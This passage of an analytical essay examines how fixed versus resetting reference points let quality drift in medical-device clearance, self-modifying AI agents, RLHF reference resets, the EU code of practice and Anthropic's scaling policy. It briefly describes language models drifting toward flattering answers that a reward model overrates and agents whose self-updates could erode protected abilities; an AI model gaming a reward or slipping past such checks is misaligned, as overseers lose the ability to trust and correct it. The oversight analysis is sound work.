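In another simulation, the developer's proposals improved for 15 time steps and then alternately got worse and better in ten-step phases. Baseline did badly. If a program rises from 0.70 on both measures to 0.80 and the developer then proposes a version at 0.72, Baseline accepts it because it beats the original, and patients lose most of the improvement. Feng and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer might defend Baseline by saying that the law requires only that a program be better than no program.

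The next table gives average results over 50 runs of each simulation. "Bad approvals" is the highest expected number of them in any 15-step window, and the last row is for a company that never updates.

| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity and specificity | Bad approvals | Rise, then swings: final sensitivity and specificity | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.779, 0.778 | 0.06 | 0.749, 0.749 | 6.30 |
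| Reset | 0.715, 0.719 | 1.18 | 0.801, 0.801 | 0.02 |
| BAC | 0.778, 0.781 | 0 | 0.799, 0.799 | 0 |
| BABR | 0.777, 0.782 | 0 | 0.799, 0.799 | 0 |
| No updates | 0.788, 0.787 | 0 | 0.697, 0.697 | 0 |

Reset did slightly better than any other policy in the simulation with swings. During the declines, each proposal was worse than the last on both measures, and Reset approves such a version only by chance. It is weak when successive versions trade one measure for the other, because every version is then better at something. A company that knew its updates would never make such trades could reasonably use Reset, though it would be relying on its own good record.

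BAC and BABR avoided both failures because a bad version has to get past all its predecessors. In the steady decline, the original blocked the second update. In the simulation with swings, the best version so far blocked the declines. If the tests make no mistakes, the rule amounts to two requirements:

1. On each measure, the new version must score at least as high as the best approved version on that measure, minus the margin.
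2. The new version must beat every approved version on at least one measure.

The first requirement sets a minimum that rises with each improvement and never falls, even through a series of small changes. Under the second, patients never get a version that is worse on every measure than one they have already had. Comparing the new version with only the best earlier one would be enough if there were a single measure, but with two or more there may be no single best version, because one can have the highest sensitivity and another the highest specificity.

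### What comparison with every earlier version costs

A good update also has to pass more tests. Feng and colleagues test against the oldest version first and stop at the first failure, which avoids the usual correction for running many tests. But BAC still has to divide its allowance of 0.2 among all the proposals in a window. An even split allows each proposal a false-approval risk of a little over 1%, compared with 5% under Reset. The developer needs more data to meet that standard, and patients use the older version in the meantime.

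The delay was noticeable when a developer kept retraining the same model on more data. Average sensitivity over the 40 time steps was 0.825 under BAC, 0.840 under Reset and 0.922 when the developer could release every update without a test. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the model therefore missed 15 more under BAC than under Reset, and 97 more than under unrestricted updating. By the end, sensitivity was nearly the same under the three policies, at 0.952, 0.956 and 0.958. BABR did no better than BAC on average, because the improvements were too gradual to add much to its allowance.

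Faster progress made the difference between BAC and BABR easier to see. When each proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures, average sensitivity was 0.753 under BAC, 0.757 under BABR and 0.771 under Reset. The paper's text gives an average difference of 4% between the final versions under BABR and Reset, but its results table has both ending at 0.802. If the table is correct, the drawback of comparing with every earlier version is mostly delay. That delay could still be serious for a disease where a missed diagnosis is fatal.

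A more serious limitation is that the guarantees assume a stable population of patients. Feng and colleagues simulated a population that changed over time, so that updates that were worse on average looked better at certain times. BAC approved some of these updates, and sensitivity ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 for a company that never updated. The old versions were still available for comparison, but test results from a few months earlier no longer predicted which version would do better. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy. They also suggest a full expert review every couple of years, because no automatic policy could control mistakes indefinitely without rejecting many good updates.

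Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, relaxes the assumption of stability by letting the program decline to make a prediction, at a fixed loss. Suppose a completely wrong prediction has a loss of 1, declining has a loss of 0.10 and the margin is 0.02. Feng's method then keeps the expected average loss at or below 0.12, whatever versions the developer proposes. The reference point is the loss assigned to leaving the decision to a doctor, which stays fixed as the program changes. The guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the population changes, and correct diagnoses for the patients used in monitoring. For cancer, those diagnoses may take years to arrive.

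### Medical devices that inherit their clearance

Under US law, a company can get 510(k) clearance to sell many kinds of medical device by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The predicate may have been cleared the same way, so the last device in the family that anyone tested in patients may be decades old.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traced one such family, that of DePuy's ASR XL hip implant, back through 95 devices and more than five decades. It also cites the joint registry for England and Wales, where about 13% of patients with the implant needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010.

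Another problem was that the ASR XL combined features from several predicates, each of which counted as safe, as Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) explain in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*. Nobody tested the combination in patients before it went on sale. Similarly, a software developer could compare a new version's sensitivity with that of one earlier version and its specificity with that of another, choosing the weaker predecessor on each measure. Feng's all-versions rule prevents this by requiring a new version to be compared with each predecessor on every measure at once.

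Lefkovich and Rothenberg also traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. Its family contained 50 devices in 15 of the agency's product categories, including a 1981 machine for freezing tissue. They regard the number of categories as evidence of "predicate creep", in which small differences from one predicate to the next add up to a very different device. There are good reasons for a surgical robot to differ from a freezing machine, and the differences don't necessarily make it worse. Reviewers can use the lineage to decide where to look for untested changes, but they would need clinical results to measure a loss of safety or benefit, and those are scarce. An earlier study of surgical robots, which Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite, found that only 7.3% of clearances included clinical data.

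AI devices are now forming their own chains of predicates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 155 AI devices that received 510(k) clearance in 2024. They relied on 141 different main predicates, of which 137 had themselves received 510(k) clearance and 50 did not use AI. Among AI devices for intensive care, *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* found three whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body or types of image. A similar score for reading one kind of scan is weak evidence of how well a program reads another.

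### FDA rules on accumulated changes and planned updates

The FDA counts small changes to a medical device together between one clearance and the next. Under its regulations, a company must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) tells companies to compare each modified device with the most recently cleared version. A company that makes four minor changes should compare the result of all four with the cleared device, not just the fourth version with the third, and apply again once the cumulative effect is significant. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) uses the same threshold for software.

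Comparing each changed device with the version the FDA last cleared is much better than comparing it with the version immediately before it. The reference point stays fixed while the company makes changes on its own authority, and moves only when the FDA has reviewed the result. But the guidance doesn't call for continued comparison with versions cleared earlier, so ten successive clearances could each accept a small loss. The company also makes the first judgment about each change, and documents any it considers too minor to report.

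A program that learns from new data might need a new application every few months under these rules. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting companies describe their planned changes, and how they would test them, in advance. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. A company can now ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and needs no new application for updates that follow the plan. If another company later uses the device as a predicate, the law requires the new product to be compared with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan, which guards against one kind of drift.

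That protects the next company's starting point, but patients who use the updated program depend on the tests in the plan. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity when the FDA authorised it. Suppose updates raise both to 93%, and the plan has a margin of five points. If the plan compares new versions only with the original, it would accept one with 83% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If it compares them with every approved version, both figures must be at least 88%, and at least one must exceed 93%. The company would need to keep every approved version working so that it can run them all on the same new scans, including during a bridge test, which directly compares a new reference version with the one it replaces.

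## Replacing a reference point without losing the cumulative record

A company can compare an update with every approved version only while it can still run the old ones. A program written for a discontinued scanner may not accept today's images, and a company that rents its model from a supplier loses access when the supplier withdraws it. The company then needs a new reference version. If it adopts the current version and resets the total to zero, the total will omit all earlier losses.

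A fixed reference can also become too easy to match. Feng and colleagues found that medical software that has improved can lose much of the gain and still pass a comparison with its original version.

Sometimes the measure itself becomes obsolete. If every version now gets full marks on a test, the test can't detect a small loss. A harder test could, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

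All of these are good reasons to replace a reference, but a developer whose next update is about to fail also benefits from declaring the old reference obsolete. The replacement procedure should therefore protect the record even when the stated reason is a pretext.

### A procedure for changing the marker

Suppose the old survey fixes the edge of the strip by its distance from an oak, and the oak is dying. The rule allows five metres of encroachment in total, and the fence already stands three metres inside the line. The council wants to measure from a concrete post in future.

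1. The council publishes its reason, with the evidence, before anyone measures anything.
2. It keeps the old map and the log of moves, and leaves the oak standing until the comparison is finished.
3. A surveyor locates the line from the oak and from the post on the same day, and finds that the new line lies between 0 and 20 centimetres inside the old one.
4. The council charges those 20 centimetres to the total by lowering the cap to 4.8 metres from the new line.
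5. Someone other than the neighbour approves the change, such as an independent land registrar.

The fence still can't end up more than five metres inside the original line. If the council had made the fence's current position the new line and kept the five-metre allowance, the neighbour could have moved the fence a total of eight metres from the original line.

The fourth step can be slightly unfair to the neighbour, who loses 20 centimetres of allowance if the two lines in fact coincide. A more precise survey would reduce this loss. Ignoring the survey error would be worse, because the owner could then lose two metres over ten changes of marker without anyone moving the fence unlawfully. An owner who knows the total encroachment can still agree to give up land, but the council should record that decision separately from any change of marker.

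### Lonkar's rule for agents that change themselves

AI agents can now rewrite their own instructions, memories and tools in response to past work, even if the underlying model stays the same. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which of these changes to keep.

The rule compares each proposed version with both the version now in use and a fixed reference version. The proposed version must beat the one in use by a set amount on at least one main objective, such as the share of tasks completed. On each protected ability, it may score no more than a set margin below the fixed reference version. It must also meet requirements that no score can offset, such as limits on which tools the agent may use. A version that passes then runs on a small part of the real work before the operator adopts it permanently.

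It makes sense to use two references, the latest version to judge whether an update is worth installing, and a fixed one to judge whether the agent has lost too much since the start.

However, an objective has no minimum unless it is also on the protected list. Two unprotected objectives can both decline even though every update passes, if each update improves one at the expense of the other. This happened in Feng and colleagues' simulation of medical software, in which each update was compared only with the latest version. Lonkar's rule lets the operator stop this decline by listing a measure as both an objective and a protected measure, with a separate test for each.

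### The cumulative bound

Lonkar lets the operator replace the fixed reference only after a bridge test between the proposed reference and the current one. The test uses fresh tasks and has its own tolerance, set in advance.

Let *Q*(*A*) be version *A*'s expected score on one protected ability, on a scale from 0 to 1. The references so far are *A*₀, *A*₁ and so on up to *A*ₖ. If the bridge test from *A*ᵢ to *A*ᵢ₊₁ has a tolerance of ρᵢ, passing it establishes that:

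*Q*(*A*ᵢ₊₁) − *Q*(*A*ᵢ) ≥ −ρᵢ

The version now in use, *A*, has passed against the latest reference with a margin of ε:

*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*ₖ) ≥ −ε

When we add all these inequalities, each intermediate reference appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*₀) ≥ −(ε + ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρₖ₋₁)

With a margin of 0.02 and five replacements at 0.01 each, the agent can have lost at most 0.07 since the beginning. An ability that started at 0.90 is still at 0.83 or better.

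If the operator had instead promoted whichever version was in use, relying on the test it had already passed, each new reference could have been 0.02 below the last, and the bound after five replacements would have been 0.12. A separate bridge test with a tighter tolerance lowers that bound by 0.05.

The bound shows the accumulated loss but doesn't limit the number of replacements. The table compares a constant tolerance with one that halves with each replacement.

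| Replacements | Largest possible loss, tolerance always 0.01 | Largest possible loss, tolerance halving from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 0.52 | Just under 0.04 |

An operator who wants a real limit therefore also has to cap the total of the tolerances. Once that total is used up, any new reference has to be demonstrably no worse than the old one.

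The operator can also improve on the worst case by recording the result of each bridge test. If a test shows that the new reference is at least 0.03 better than the old one, the operator can add 0.03 to the sum instead of subtracting 0.01. The operator has to use this adjustment carefully, because it measures the agent against the original, so a later version could lose the whole gain and still comply.

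### What the bound assumes

The sum is valid only if every bridge test uses the same measure and draws its tasks from the same population, so it can't be continued once the measure is obsolete. In that case, it is reasonable to close the old record at its final total and start a second one, after running the original version on the new test if that version still works. The two totals should stay separate, because a loss of 0.03 on an easy test can't be meaningfully added to a loss of 0.02 on a hard one.

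Lonkar also assumes that the test tasks are fresh and independent. If the agent learns from the results of a test, the operator needs new tasks for the next version. Results on ten tasks from one user's session may be correlated, so they provide less evidence than results on ten unrelated tasks.

The scoring needs checking too, because automatic evaluators can score too high, for instance if a new version writes in a style they overrate. Lonkar has the operator score a separate sample with a more trustworthy method, such as human reviewers who don't know which version they are judging, and subtract the evaluator's estimated excess. In a simulation where the evaluator overstated improvement by 0.25, a rule without this correction accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while the corrected rule accepted none. But when Lonkar drew the checking sample from tasks where the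 evaluator overstated improvement by only 0.05, the corrected rule accepted a harmful update in every run.

These simulations tested the scoring correction on random numbers rather than a working agent, and they did not test a chain of references. Lonkar says a test on a real agent is still needed.

Such a test could require many observations. All comparisons share one allowance for error, 5% in the examples, and each later comparison gets a smaller part of it. Bridge tests use the same allowance, and the count of comparisons never restarts, even after a rejected update. If a version's true result is 0.1 above the pass mark, the first comparison needs about 85,000 observations per measure under Lonkar's formulas, and the hundredth needs about 232,000.

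A bridge test with a tolerance of 0.01 needs a much larger sample. If the new reference is exactly as good as the old one, its true result is only 0.01 above the pass mark. The required sample grows with the inverse square of that gap, so the first comparison would need about 8.5 million observations. This cautious figure guarantees a high chance of passing whatever the spread of the scores. Two nearly identical versions will give the same result on most tasks, and statistical methods that use this fact should need far fewer observations. Even so, an operator should check that the tests can measure a difference of 0.01 before promising a total loss of no more than 0.07.

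### Fixed and reset references in language-model training

Developers also choose between fixed and drifting references while they train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Since those scores are imperfect, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from a reference model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, this is normally the version that existed before reinforcement learning, which already writes fluently and follows instructions. The quantity to maximise is:

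average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their probability distributions over responses. The weight β sets how strongly the formula penalizes moving away from the reference. If β is zero, the original model no longer appears in the formula. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before.

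Other methods limit each update instead. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists TRPO and PPO, two widely used algorithms, among those that restrict the divergence between successive versions. Such a limit keeps training stable but, like the limit on each move of the fence, doesn't restrict the total change. Developers can combine a limit on each update with a penalty for distance from the original.

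A small example shows what happens if the developer resets the reference to the current model. Suppose a question has two answers, and the reference model gives the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. The reward is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and β is 0.5. Under the formula, the best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by *e* raised to the power of reward/β, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. So the odds of the second answer rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. If the developer then makes the trained model the new reference and repeats the training, the odds rise by the same factor again.

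| Training rounds | Probability of the second answer | Divergence from that round's reference | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | | 0 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.09 | 2.15 |

With a fixed reference, the probability would stay at 45% however long training continued. Three rounds with resets give the same result as one round with β cut to a third, although the developer never changed β. The divergences recorded in each round also understate the total. They add up to 0.86, while the direct comparison gives 2.15. This can happen because the measure does not obey the triangle inequality.

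If the second answer is correct, 98% is an improvement. But if the reward model scores that answer higher only because it is flattering, the resets have removed most of the protection against flattery.

The best-known experiments with resets use tasks where a program can check the answer, so the reward is fairly reliable. NVIDIA's Prolonged Reinforcement Learning, or ProRL (2025), addressed the problem that such training tends to stall after a few hundred steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include ProRL, explains that the model's accumulated divergence from a fixed reference comes to outweigh the reward in the training formula. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. It also clears the running statistics that the optimiser keeps about recent updates.

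*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports using the same technique throughout a long training run, which allowed the model to keep improving while the penalty remained useful. Without enough restraint, a model's answers tend to lose variety, and the penalty prevented this more reliably than the other remedies tested, including adjusting how randomly the model picks its words. This was a reason to move the reference instead of dropping the penalty. Other developers drop the penalty and, according to the *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* survey, rely on limiting each update and carefully selecting training examples.

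These findings support resets as a way to earn more reward. They are weaker evidence that the model keeps abilities the reward doesn't cover, such as writing well in a language absent from the training problems. A reset doesn't test those abilities, and afterward the formula no longer includes the original model. A developer could add a bridge test at each reset, comparing the new reference with the old one on protected abilities, and keep a running total of the changes. Old language models are easier to keep than old medical devices, since the developer only needs to store the files and some hardware that can run them. The developer can also keep recording the divergence from the original model after the formula stops penalizing it.

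### Reference models in the EU code

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies compare a new model with an earlier one to decide how much checking the new one needs. The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models and the large-scale risks they may pose, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control.

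Under the chapter, a developer must by default do a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, tests the model and decides whether the risks are acceptable under criteria it has set in advance. It can avoid part of this work by showing that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer chooses the reference model and doesn't have to use any particular predecessor.

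To qualify, the new model must pass three checks for the risk in question. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The model's scores on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The new model must also have no known difference, for example in its safeguards, that would make the risk materially greater.

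*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the idea with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three models of different sizes. If a company trains all three together and shows that the largest is safe, it can rely on that work for a smaller model with similar safeguards.

The developer doesn't need independent evaluators for the new model before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the routine six-monthly updates to its risk report, but it must still write the report and justify the model's status in it.

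The definition of a reference model seems to prevent a chain of exempted models from drifting, with each one slightly more capable than the last and none of them fully assessed. Unless the reference model was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, it must have completed the full assessment, and the Commission's AI Office must have received the report. Suppose model A completes the assessment with a score of 60 on a test of dangerous capabilities, and model B gains an exemption with a score of 61. Because B never completed the assessment, a third model that scores 62 has to be compared with A, which scored 2 points lower.

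The chapter doesn't expressly rule out a developer's argument that B completed the assessment, since the rules excused it from the parts it skipped, but another passage counts against this reading. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the "previously exempted" parts of the full assessment for each model that relied on the old one. Requiring those parts would make little sense if an exempted model already counted as fully assessed.

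Older models are the exception. A model released before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Similarly, medical devices that reached the market before modern testing later served as predicates for new ones. This exception should matter less over time, because a new model can rely on an old one only if it is hardly more capable.

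The developer also chooses a reference for each risk separately. It might compare a new model with one predecessor for cyberattacks and with another for biological weapons, much as DePuy cited several predicates for its hip implant. The new model must match each reference on general capabilities, which limits this practice but doesn't rule out a combination of features that nobody has assessed together.

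A fully assessed model can become the next reference even if it is much more capable than the last one, and the chapter doesn't require a bridge test comparing it with the first. Instead, the chapter relies on the developer's criteria for acceptable risk to limit the cumulative change. Developers write those criteria themselves and may revise them, but they must log and explain each change. They must also keep descriptions of each model and its test results for at least ten years after release. The required records don't include the model itself, so a future evaluator might have all the old scores but no way to run the old model on a new test.

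One exemption uses a reference point that is designed to drift. Under the chapter, a developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a thief would gain little. But as downloadable models improve, the exemption covers more capable models, regardless of how dangerous the developer originally thought they were.

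### Anthropic's comparison rules

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July compares a new model with a set of earlier ones. The company publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. A similar rule, based on how much risk a model poses, covers models used only internally.

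Suppose Anthropic has analysed a model with a capability score of 100 and treats a difference of more than 10 points as significant. It then releases a model that scores 106, followed by one that scores 112. If it published no analysis of the 106 model, the reference stays at 100 and the 112 model needs an analysis because it is 12 points higher. Publishing an analysis of the 106 model would have moved the reference to 106, leaving a difference of 6 points, so the 112 model wouldn't need its own analysis. A model can't raise the reference without an analysis, which prevents the simplest kind of drift.

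A brief analysis might raise the reference point, however. The policy counts a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, as a public analysis if it covers the relevant risks. Under the EU chapter, by contrast, a reference model must normally have completed the full assessment. Still, Anthropic's regular reports must cover every publicly available model and estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, so small increases should appear there if the estimates are good.

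Anthropic has also used a single fixed model as a reference. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the sabotage risk of every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic (2026), the company's record of changes to the policy, explains that it had become hard to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a capability threshold in its earlier rules. Comparing new models with Opus 4.5 was easier. Anthropic published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

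The policy also permits a counterfactual comparison, in which Anthropic argues that its own models add little to the danger that other companies' models would pose anyway. Every company can make the same argument while the total risk grows. The policy offers partial protection. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, and Anthropic must still acknowledge risks that are significant in absolute terms.

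The rules went through five versions between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. This separates proposal from approval, but both stay within the company that the rules restrict.

Some changes relaxed the rules and others tightened them. In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing lowered their quality. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside review of its risk reports. The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, the policy had committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the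 whole industry.

Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for several versions of its policy, each showing the changes from the previous version, but it lists none for the February rewrite. To see how far the policy has moved since 2023, a reader has to compare the first version directly with the current one, which is possible because Anthropic has kept the old versions online.
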